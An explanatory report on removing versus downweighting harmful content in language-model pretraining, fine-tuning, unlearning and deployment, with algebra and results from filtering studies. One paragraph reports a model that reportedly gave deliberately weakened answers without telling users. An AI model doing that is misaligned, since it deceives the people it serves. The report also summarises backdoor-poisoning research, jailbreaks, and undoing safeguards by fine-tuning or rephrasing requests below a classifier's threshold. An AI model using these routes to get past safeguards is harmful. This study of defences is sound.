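# Removal versus Downweighting in AI Safety Interventions

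## What is the difference between removing and downweighting, and when can each be right?

AI developers can remove or downweight material they suspect is harmful, such as a web page about nerve agents in a training set, a skill that a finished model already has, or a question that a user has just typed. Removal eliminates the item's influence, while downweighting keeps the item but reduces its influence. Engineers faced this choice with junk text before they faced it with dangerous knowledge. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of how developers clean their training data, describes filters that discard web pages too unlike a reference set drawn partly from Wikipedia and books. Which treatment works better depends mostly on how fast an item's benefit and harm grow with its influence, and we can state this relationship exactly with a little algebra.

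### Where the choice arises

The choice between removing and downweighting comes up at each stage of developing a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic used removal at this stage in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They scored every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, deleted those above a cut-off, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Downweighting would keep those documents but sample them less often. *ToReMi* (2025) argues that fixed filters tend to throw away valuable text and introduce bias, and proposes adjusting weights by topic during training instead.

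Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on selected examples, which adapts the pretrained model to a task or teaches it to act as an assistant. A developer who finds bad examples in the set can drop them. *MASCRDM* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that downweights or rewrites examples that express prejudice about race, religion, age and similar traits, instead of dropping them.

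Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. The hard version removes the knowledge by changing the model's parameters, the internal numbers set by training. One family of methods trains the model in reverse on the text it should forget. A softer version leaves the knowledge in place and weakens its effect while the model is generating text. *TRACE* (2026) describes edits of this kind, which are stronger for concepts with higher harm scores.

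Once a model is in public use, a hard safeguard refuses the request or blocks the output, while a soft one gives the user a more limited response. For example, when a safety classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Both removing and downweighting require a way to find the harmful items, usually a classifier, which is often a smaller model. The classifier gives each item a score that estimates how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer removes or downweights items that score above a chosen threshold. Harmless items above the threshold are false positives, and harmful items below it are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.

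In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents, 50 are harmful. A classifier flags 80 documents, 40 of them harmful. Its precision is 40/80, or 50%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. It produces 40 false positives and 10 false negatives. A lower threshold would catch some of the 10 missed documents but would also flag more harmless ones.

Precision in practice can be much worse than that. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used an existing classifier to grade a web corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), then had a stronger language model regrade a sample. Of 975 documents the classifier had graded severe, the stronger model confirmed 2.7% and placed 61% in the benign range; the rest fell in between. Typical false positives were domain-registration records, search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals.

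Minder and colleagues still kept a low threshold because they planned to insert a short written reflection into each flagged document. A false positive would only add an unnecessary comment to a harmless page, whereas deletion would have removed the page. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens to an item after it is flagged. Their audit sampled only flagged text, so it did not measure recall. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also prioritizes missing as little harmful text as possible, taking the higher of two scores for each document. It adds rewritten versions of harmful text to preserve historical and scientific facts.

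### Removal as a weight of zero

A model learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training text. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on item i and wᵢ for the weight that the developer gives that item. For a batch of m items the training loss is then

L = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₘℓₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

which is the form that Zhang and colleagues use. Removal allows only two values of w, 0 and 1. Downweighting allows everything between them. Zhang and colleagues rule out zero, so their system never discards an example outright. Since the weights also appear in the denominator, taking influence from one item hands it to the others. Sampling an item with probability w, in place of shrinking its loss, has much the same effect on average, with more luck involved in any single run.

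It is hard to tell how much the weights contribute in that system, because it also adjusts the model's internal components during training. On one model, the full system moved a stereotyping score from 64.46 to 63.00, where 50 means no preference.

An item can be given zero weight without being deleted from the data. Minder and colleagues trained a "filtered" comparison model with the harmful documents still in the data, so that every model trained on identical batches, but switched off the loss on all of those documents' tokens (words or pieces of words). The model learned nothing from the documents, so this counts as removal. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps the harmless rest of a page.

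Several treatments that people group with downweighting do not lower a weight at all:

- **Tagging** puts a marker in front of flagged text and trains on the text as usual, so that developers can later steer the model away from whatever follows the marker. Chen and colleagues object that the model still acquires the harmful knowledge, and that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, might draw it out.
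- **Isolating** also trains on the material, but tries to confine what the model learns to a part that the developer can switch off.
- **Holding**, or quarantine, sets the item aside. Its weight today is zero, exactly as with removal, but somebody can review the item and release it later.

Rewriting belongs on the same list, since the model trains on a different text. Strictly, downweighting means using a weight between 0 and 1, while "soft alternative" covers any treatment short of removal. An objection to one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, Chen and colleagues' objection to tagging applies only partly to downweighting and not at all to quarantine.

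### When a partial weight can win

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful. Using the item at weight w brings a benefit B(w) and, if the item is harmful, a harm H(w). Measure both in the same units and let both be zero when w is zero. The expected value of using the item is

V(w) = B(w) − p·H(w)

Removal always yields V(0) = 0, so any other weight has to do better than zero.

If benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the weight, so that B = bw and H = hw, then V = (b − ph)w. This is a straight line, so its highest point between w = 0 and w = 1 is at one end. Full use is best if p is below b/h, and removal is best if p is above it. If p equals b/h, every weight gives V = 0. A threshold is therefore optimal, and a developer who grades the weights by score can only lose value.

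Statisticians know this result from studying errors with unequal losses. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives Elkan's rule, which is to flag an item when its probability of being positive exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP and C_FN are the losses from a false positive and a false negative. In the present model, a false positive forfeits the benefit b, so C_FP = b. After a false negative, the developer suffers the harm h but still collects the benefit, so C_FN = h − b. The threshold is therefore b/h again.

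Now some invented numbers. Let p = 0.4 and H = 5w, so that the expected harm is 2w.

With B = w, V = w − 2w = −w. V is negative for every positive weight, so removal is best. This item is well above the threshold b/h, which is 0.2.

If the benefit instead saturates early, with B = √w, a quarter of the weight gives half the benefit. Then V = √w − 2w, and its slope, 1/(2√w) − 2, is zero where √w = 1/4, at w = 0.0625. The slope is positive below that point and negative above it, so V has its maximum there, at 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. This partial weight is better than both removal (0) and full use (−1). The margin for error is small, though, because V falls back to zero at w = 0.25 and is about −0.29 at half weight. A developer who halves the weight of doubtful items because half seems moderate would do worse here than one who removes them.

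In the last case, the harm saturates early, with B = w and H = 5√w, so V = w − 2√w. Removal is best again, because V is negative for every weight above zero and falls to −1 at full weight. At w = 0.0625, the developer gets one sixteenth of the benefit and a quarter of the harm. If p were only 0.1, full use would be best, with V = 0.5, and the small weight would be worse than either full use or removal.

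| Benefit and harm, with p = 0.4 | V at w = 0 | V at w = 0.0625 | V at w = 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = w, H = 5w | 0 | −0.0625 | −1 | 0 |
| B = √w, H = 5w | 0 | 0.125 | −1 | 0.0625 |
| B = w, H = 5√w | 0 | −0.4375 | −1 | 0 |

A partial weight can be the unique best choice only if V rises and then starts to fall before w reaches 1. At the best such weight, a little more exposure adds as much benefit as expected harm, so B′(w) = p·H′(w). If V is straight or bends upward throughout, either w = 0 or w = 1 is at least as good as any weight between them.

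The square root favors downweighting too much because it is infinitely steep at zero, so even an item that is certainly harmful gets a weight of 0.01. A curve with a finite initial slope is more sensible. With B = 2w − w² and H = 5w, the best weight falls from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 0.4, and beyond that removal is best. The best approach then combines the two, removing the worst items and giving graded weights to the doubtful ones.

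### Which curve is the real one?

The best-measured case of saturating benefit comes from filtering text for quality rather than harm. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model's technical report, compares ways of choosing web text when good text is scarce. Flat filters kept the top 50, 30, 10 or 5% of documents by quality score and repeated them as often as necessary. The graded scheme dropped the bottom 40% and weighted the rest by quality, with weights above 1 meaning repetition, so that the best text appeared up to seven times. In tests on models with one billion parameters, the graded scheme had the lowest prediction error in all three subject areas. Its error was 0.740 in mathematics and 0.719 in code, against 0.843 and 0.880 for the best flat filter. The likely reason is diminishing returns, since the 5% filter had to repeat each page about eleven times and the later repeats probably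 added little.

The benefit curve also shifts with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared a raw web crawl with filtered versions, including one that kept 28.2% of the data and another that kept 13%. The raw crawl gave better results only when the model was large enough and trained for enough steps. A weight tuned on a small model could therefore be too low for a large one. Both studies deal with ordinary junk. For dangerous text, the argument for an early benefit depends on the disputed idea that a model needs some exposure to harm to recognize it.

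Harm may saturate early too, since a few harmful documents can sometimes be enough to change a model. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) starts from 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 10% of them harmful, and learns low weights for examples that resemble known harmful data and high weights for those that resemble a small trusted set. The resulting model's harmfulness score was 0.426 with no treatment, 0.377 with only the weights, 0.205 with only the deletion of the lowest-weighted fifth of the examples, and 0.197 with both. The paper's explanation is that severely harmful examples give the model's parameters small pushes that can add up.

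That fits a harm curve with a steep start, but the experiment may have barely downweighted anything. As the paper defines them, the weights sum to one over the whole dataset and then pass through an exponential function, which would leave nearly all of them almost equal. If the experiment ran that way, the "weights alone" condition was a very mild form of downweighting, and its poor result is weak evidence against a weight of 0.01. The result for deletion is more solid. Deletion discarded 1,000 examples to catch at most 500 harmful ones, so at least half of the discarded examples were harmless. Losing them did not lower the model's helpfulness score, which rose slightly from 3.76 to 3.83.

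The trade-off is easier to see during generation. On one test set, *TRACE* compares full-strength edits for every harmful concept with edits scaled by harm score. Full-strength edits cut the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies, to 17%, compared with 41% for scaled edits. But they also spoiled 30 of 200 safe answers, while scaled edits spoiled 10. *TRACE* settles on the scaled edits. Whether that is the right choice depends on how many requests are harmful. If, hypothetically, one request in a thousand were harmful, full-strength edits would spoil about 400 extra safe answers for each extra attack they stopped.

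### Where the model breaks down

V(w) requires p to be a true probability. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on decisions where some errors are worse than others, points out that the optimal threshold requires calibrated estimates, meaning that of all items scored 0.4, about 40% really are harmful. Many classifiers only rank items. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939 by trying a range of thresholds, measuring the trained models and picking a good compromise. They did not mean that losing one harmless document is about fifteen times as bad as keeping one document on weapons, which is what 0.939 would imply as a calibrated probability. This kind of trial and error can find a good threshold without calibration, because a threshold needs only a sound ranking and one well-chosen cut. Graded weights need to be right all along the scale, so miscalibration hurts downweighting more.

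The weight assigned to data may also differ from its actual influence on training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that loss weights shape a deep network early in training and matter less with each pass over the data, provided the network can separate the classes in its training set. Some common training techniques restored part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on toy problems and a standard image collection, with consistent results. Pretraining passes over most text only a few times, so the fading is probably a bigger concern in fine-tuning, where several passes over a small dataset are normal. A weight of zero avoids this problem because the data has no influence, however many passes are made.

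Some systems recompute the weights during training, which creates a feedback loop. *Antibody* (2026) gives an example a small weight when the model is much more likely to refuse than to give the harmful answer. But training on harmful examples makes refusals less likely, which raises the weights on those examples. The method adds a round of preparation before fine-tuning to keep these weights low.

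Items also interact, which V(w) ignores because it values each item separately. Deleting one recipe achieves nothing if twenty copies remain, and two papers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Similarly, in deployment, Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so Anthropic warns users that content they never typed can trigger a block.

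Someone who learns where a threshold lies can rephrase a request until it falls below that threshold, so p depends on the policy. Anthropic bills users for certain refused requests, even when the refusal comes before any output, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

### Four kinds of mistake

A **false positive** is a harmless item treated as harmful, such as a safety data sheet deleted as chemical-weapons material, and its value is lost. Anthropic accepts many of these in biology because it judges that misuse there could be catastrophic. Using a milder intervention than removal reduces the loss from each false positive, but can also hide the mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to a small class of requests, an estimated 0.03% of traffic, without telling the user. A researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake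 would have had no way to know, and so no reason to complain. Rerouting requests with a visible notice at least lets the user object.

Removal and downweighting both apply only to items the classifier flags, so a **false negative** (a harmful item it misses) keeps its full weight either way.

A classifier built on a **wrong definition of harm** can apply that definition accurately and still flag the wrong documents. Its precision and recall can look excellent because the test labels share the error. Chen and colleagues' best classifier, a large model with written instructions, scored 0.96 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. When they added it to their filter, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They suggest that their synthetic test documents differed from real web pages and that harm has nuances that short written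 instructions miss. Definitions of harm also depend on values. The fine-tuning paper with the learned weights acknowledges that safety is culturally dependent and that its method inherits the norms of whoever compiled the reference data.

A **definition can go out of date** even if it was right when the developer wrote it. The same paper relies on a fixed collection of harmful examples and acknowledges that new styles of attack, such as jailbreaks in other languages, would require a new collection. Content can also become less harmful over time. For example, details of a software flaw lose most of their danger once everyone has installed the fix. A developer can update a deployment classifier without retraining the main model, but a pretraining filter builds its definition into the model permanently.

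The p in V(w) accounts only for the first two kinds of mistake. If the definition is wrong or outdated, a dangerous item can receive a score near zero and go into training at full weight, no matter how carefully the developer chose the curve.

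## What does deleting harmful text from pretraining data achieve, and what else does it delete?

Developers who delete text before pretraining have to decide what to remove before they have a model to test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail an attempt to build language models that know ordinary biology but little of the biology most relevant to weapons, and that stay ignorant when someone tries to teach them. The approach was intended for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, and whose copies a developer cannot recall once they are public.

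### A filter, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues took their definition of harm from 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP, a public project that measures hazardous knowledge through related facts that are fairly harmless in themselves. They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to process 15,231 of the papers and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A second pass removed terms unrelated to biological risk, and a statistical check removed those that appear mostly in general biology papers. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms, some of them still quite broad, such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics".

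Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set. This search takes little compute and clears 91.58% of web documents. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled examples. It reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The team set this threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, preferring to delete too much rather than too little. A variant with a threshold of 0.5 deleted 0.94% of web documents.

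The last step is to train models from scratch on the remaining text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of "annealing" data, which contains more science and more examples of following instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once so that every model trained on the same amount. Building and running both stages of the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training a model.

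O'Brien and colleagues compared two main filter settings. The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document that the blocklist flags. It removed 8.42% of web documents (about 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter treats web documents the same way but keeps flagged annealing documents if the classifier clears them, so it removed 4.96% of annealing documents.

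### What the filtered models lacked

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the four-option WMDP biology questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the options together and has to give the right one the highest probability. Chance is 25% on both versions.

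| Model | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General knowledge (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

Both filtered models score about at chance on the harder version. On multiple choice, the weak filter halved the margin over chance, from 18 points to 9, and the strong filter cut it by 42%. Some of the remaining margin may be test-taking skill. General knowledge did not decline, and the weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one reading test and is probably luck. The team claims no loss only for abilities unrelated to the target, so the effect on legitimate biology close to it is unclear.

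O'Brien and colleagues also tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' hazard scores. The team concedes that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the main obstacle for an attacker, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

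Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of hazardous papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A search tool could therefore supply much of what the filter removed, though a person could run the same search without the model. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no defense stopped an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

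Besides deleting text, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology to the annealing data. This often raised the filtered models' hazard scores, perhaps because even wrong biology made the models better at guessing.

### A smaller effect, and a misleading test

The weapons filter that Chen and colleagues built had a smaller effect. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, give or take 0.4 points each. They call this a 33% relative reduction because they measure it from the 25% that guessing would score:

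(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so if both scores were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, code or prose. By the same formula, the weak filter in the biology experiment achieved a 50% reduction on multiple choice, although the models and questions differ too much for a strict comparison.

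Chen and colleagues' best-scoring classifier, which failed as a filter as described in the previous section, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. The same model wrote the harmless test documents by answering ordinary science questions, and a version of it that does not refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Every test document was an answer to an exam question, whereas real web pages move between topics and mix harmless passages with hazardous ones.

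The order of the steps probably mattered too. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so it ran after a small fine-tuned classifier. If deletion required both to flag a document, Sonnet could not catch anything the small classifier had missed. It could only return flagged documents to the training set, including hazardous ones its instructions didn't cover. That would explain a weak filter but not the slight rise in the weapons score, which may be noise. Chen and colleagues discovered the problem only by training models on the filtered data, which takes far more compute than scoring a classifier.

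### Deleting words instead of pages

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford compare deleting individual tokens with deleting whole documents. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as a stand-in for the related knowledge they wanted to keep.

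Labeling individual tokens (words or pieces of words) is harder than labeling pages. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features with describable meanings, and found 600 features related to medicine. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated at least one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to score the whole corpus.

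Deleting whole documents to remove medical text discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical text scattered through the rest. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were labeled medical, while 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

Rathi and Radford express a filter's strength as a compute slowdown. They measure how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimate how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model to the same level. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document deletion, the figure was about 1/30. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

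The gap is clearer in free answers than on exams, where both kinds of filtering brought scores close to chance on two sets of medical questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one token-filtered model replied that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute, while the document-filtered model at least mentioned contaminated food. A user who did not know the subject could not tell from the confident tone that a filter had deleted the relevant text.

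Developers can filter tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves the flagged words in place as context but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal also skips this training, but it replaces the words with a blank placeholder so the model never sees them. To compare how well each method resists relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared the results with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts knowledge in a model that has already been trained. At the largest size, a document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to reach that level as an RMU-treated one. Loss masking raised this to 3 times and token removal to 13 times. A model that reads medical words as context probably still learns something about what they mean, so it has less to relearn.

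An advantage of 1.5 times is far below the more than tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found for document deletion. They compared deletion with different methods and measured success differently, but the subject may also matter. Their blocklist flagged less than a tenth of web documents, while medical words appeared in about three quarters of the documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus. Deleting documents probably works best on a narrow subject that documents on other topics rarely mention.

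### How accurate does the filter need to be?

Rathi and Radford also flipped a random share of the classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the altered labels. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when the labels were good, but further errors did little extra damage when the labels were already poor. Their best classifier had an error rate of 11% against the reference labels, so better labels could plausibly have improved even their strongest filter.

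A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, which Rathi and Radford argue suits large models in particular. Filtering at a low threshold deletes nearly all of the medical text and much, but not all, of the harmless text. A large model learns efficiently enough to pick up the harmless subjects from what remains, but it has almost no medical text to learn from. In the expected-value model from the previous section, the benefit b of one more harmless document shrinks as models grow, so the best threshold b/h falls too.

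The experiments support the trend only up to 521 million parameters, and at those sizes aggressive filtering still made models worse on every measure. The earlier finding that large models can do better when trained on a raw web crawl than on filtered text also suggests that the discarded text remains useful at scale.

### Harmless text that filters delete

The biology blocklist had 44% precision at 98% recall on the larger of its two test sets, so more than half of the documents it flagged there were harmless. Most of that test set consisted of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and more than a third of the documents were hazardous. The blocklist's precision on web text was much lower. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it labeled only about 8,500 of them hazardous, a precision of 11%. At that rate,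 roughly 30 million of the 35 million web documents that the strong filter deleted were harmless. Scores on the general-knowledge tests barely changed, but few of the questions concern the subjects of the deleted pages.

Filters can also delete mentions of some groups of people more than others. Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of web text for *What Are They Filtering Out?* and counted the mentions of named people that each would remove. They used a public database to sort the people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows four of the seven filters.

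| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modeled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

Within each origin group, the word lists and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Perspective, another widely used classifier, showed almost no difference. The quality filters removed mentions of men more often, but they were poor at finding harm. One deleted 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful.

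Part of the gender gap arises because the filters are meant to remove sexual content. The obscenity list mostly matched sexual words, and pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women that this list and the other harm filters removed. Other matches look like mistakes, such as "married to", which was among the five most frequent matches for the hate-speech list. The filters also often flag different sentences. A profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the toxicity classifier in the table flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train models on the filtered text, so they measured the gap in the data but not its effect on what a model writes about women.

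### Harmful text that filters miss

The blocklist's 98% recall is also less certain than it looks, because the test papers came from the same collection as the keywords. O'Brien and colleagues added versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, but the only web documents in the test were ones the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist could miss a forum post that described a dangerous procedure in everyday words, and the test would not reveal it.

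Whether a few missed documents matter depends on how much a model can learn from them. One warning comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The attack needed nearly the same number of planted documents even though the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest.

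If the effect of ordinary harmful text depended on the number of harmful documents rather than their share of the corpus, filters would have to improve as datasets grew. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 harmful documents and a filter catches 98% of them, leaving 200. In a corpus 40 times as large with the same mix, the same filter would leave 8,000. To leave only 200, it would have to catch 99.95%.

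Ordinary harmful text is probably less potent than planted text. An attacker designs every planted document to teach the same association, while stray pages about virology teach many different facts. The filtering experiments so far are also more encouraging, since Rathi and Radford's imperfect filters became more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filters miss. Souly and colleagues' result applies more directly to deliberate attacks, and an attacker who knows the blocklist can avoid its terms.

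### Correcting mistakes after training

If the filter deletes harmless text by mistake, the developer can supply that text in the prompt, since filtered models can use what they read there. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

The developer can also train the deleted text back in. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. They infer this from runs in which filtering began late. Starting 40% of the way through training made the filter about ten times less effective, so most of the benefit comes from filtering early. If they are right, a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to vetted users without training twice from scratch.

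This evidence is indirect, because the models in those runs trained on medical text first and filtered text afterward, whereas a correction would reverse the order. The relearning experiments are a closer match, and in them filtered models did catch up with the unfiltered model at predicting medical text, though the researchers did not check whether exam scores also recovered. Undoing token removal took almost nine times as many tokens as undoing document deletion in the same experiments, which suggests that corrections require more training when the protection is stronger.

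Someone has to notice the mistake first. The botulism answer is obviously wrong, but nothing in it suggests that filtering caused the error. A developer who keeps the deleted documents, with a record of why the filter flagged each one, can at least check whether it did.

A false negative is harder to correct. Removing a missed document from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the reliable remedy is to filter again and retrain. For one 6.9-billion-parameter model, O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 chips, and a leading commercial model would need far more. Catching the problem partway through training is only a limited help, because filtering is much less effective when it starts late. Suppressing the knowledge afterward or blocking requests for it takes less compute than retraining.

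Developers cannot correct copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but users can fill in harmless knowledge that filtering removed by supplying documents or fine-tuning the model. This is a good reason to accept many false positives when filtering an open-weight model's training data, provided that the subject is narrow enough for the lost text to be tolerable.

### What developers disclose

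Outsiders can rarely tell how a company has made this trade-off. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Most did not release the code for their filters, and recent descriptions were often generic. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues observed that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how well it worked.

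Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has one paragraph on safety filtering of the pretraining data for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed duplicates and sexual content, and removed or redacted personal data. The company left filters for individual harms to future work. The paragraph does not state how much text the filters removed or compare Beam with an unfiltered model.

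The report is much more specific about later safety training, including the mix of harmful and harmless requests. Reflection rates Beam's biological-weapons risk as "Limited", meaning it sees no material increase over comparable open models. But anyone can download and fine-tune Beam, and O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can undo existing types of post-training safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

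## Do models trained without harmful text fail to recognize harm?

Some researchers think that successfully filtering harmful text out of pretraining data can make a model less safe. A model trained on very little abusive text may not recognize abuse, and it has no basis for refusing a request it doesn't recognize as harmful. If these researchers are right, developers should keep some harmful text in pretraining, perhaps at a reduced weight.

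"Recognizing harm" can refer to at least four abilities: classifying a text as harmful when asked, refusing a harmful request, explaining why something is harmful, and drawing fine distinctions, such as between a parent and a poisoner who both ask about household chemicals. The studies on the two sides of this dispute mostly measured different abilities, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

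### Filtering toxic text out of web data

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently selected text. For one set of models, they deleted every document that scored above a threshold on Perspective, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults, threats and similar content. They then fine-tuned each model on labeled examples of offensive and hateful text and tested whether it could identify new examples. They also measured how often the models produced toxic text when given prompts designed to draw it out.

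The table shows the results for C4, a large collection of web pages. The changes are averages over several tests, relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Documents deleted | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
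| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering reduced both toxic generation and the ability to identify toxicity, but at very different rates. A threshold of 0.5 cut toxic generation by about a third and barely affected identification. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 cut generation by another 17 points and almost tripled the loss in identification. On a second collection, the Pile, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 also reduced generation only a little and harmed identification relatively more. Documents that score between 0.3 and 0.5 are borderline cases, and a model may need them to learn to distinguish toxic text from non-toxic text.

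The smaller changes in the table may be partly noise, since Longpre and colleagues report scores for unfiltered C4 in two places, and these differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. The generation results probably make the filter look more effective than it is, because Perspective scores were used both to select the documents to delete and to evaluate much of the output.

Having less training text does not seem to be the main cause of the loss in identification. Identification improved by 1.8% when a filter for writing quality removed 54% of C4. However, toxic documents tend to be longer and better written than others, partly because books contain a lot of strong language. The strictest toxicity filter also lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%, so some of the loss in identification may come from weaker general language skills.

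### Adding toxic text to clean data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of lost text by keeping the clean data constant. They trained models of the open OLMo design, with about one billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive posts. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in five-point steps and trained on each mixture twice.

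Li and colleagues measured detection by showing the models statements from ToxiGen, a machine-written collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and asking for a "yes" or "no" on whether each was toxic. The models were not fine-tuned for this task but were given four worked examples in the prompt. Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose. The study had no comparison model trained on harmless forum posts, so some of the improvement could come from exposure to informal writing rather than toxicity.

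They also looked for knowledge of toxicity inside the models. As a model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of the text from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and labels the text toxic if the sum is above a cutoff. The probe does not change the model. If it works on texts it was not fitted to, the activations contain information about toxicity in an accessible form, although the model may not use it.

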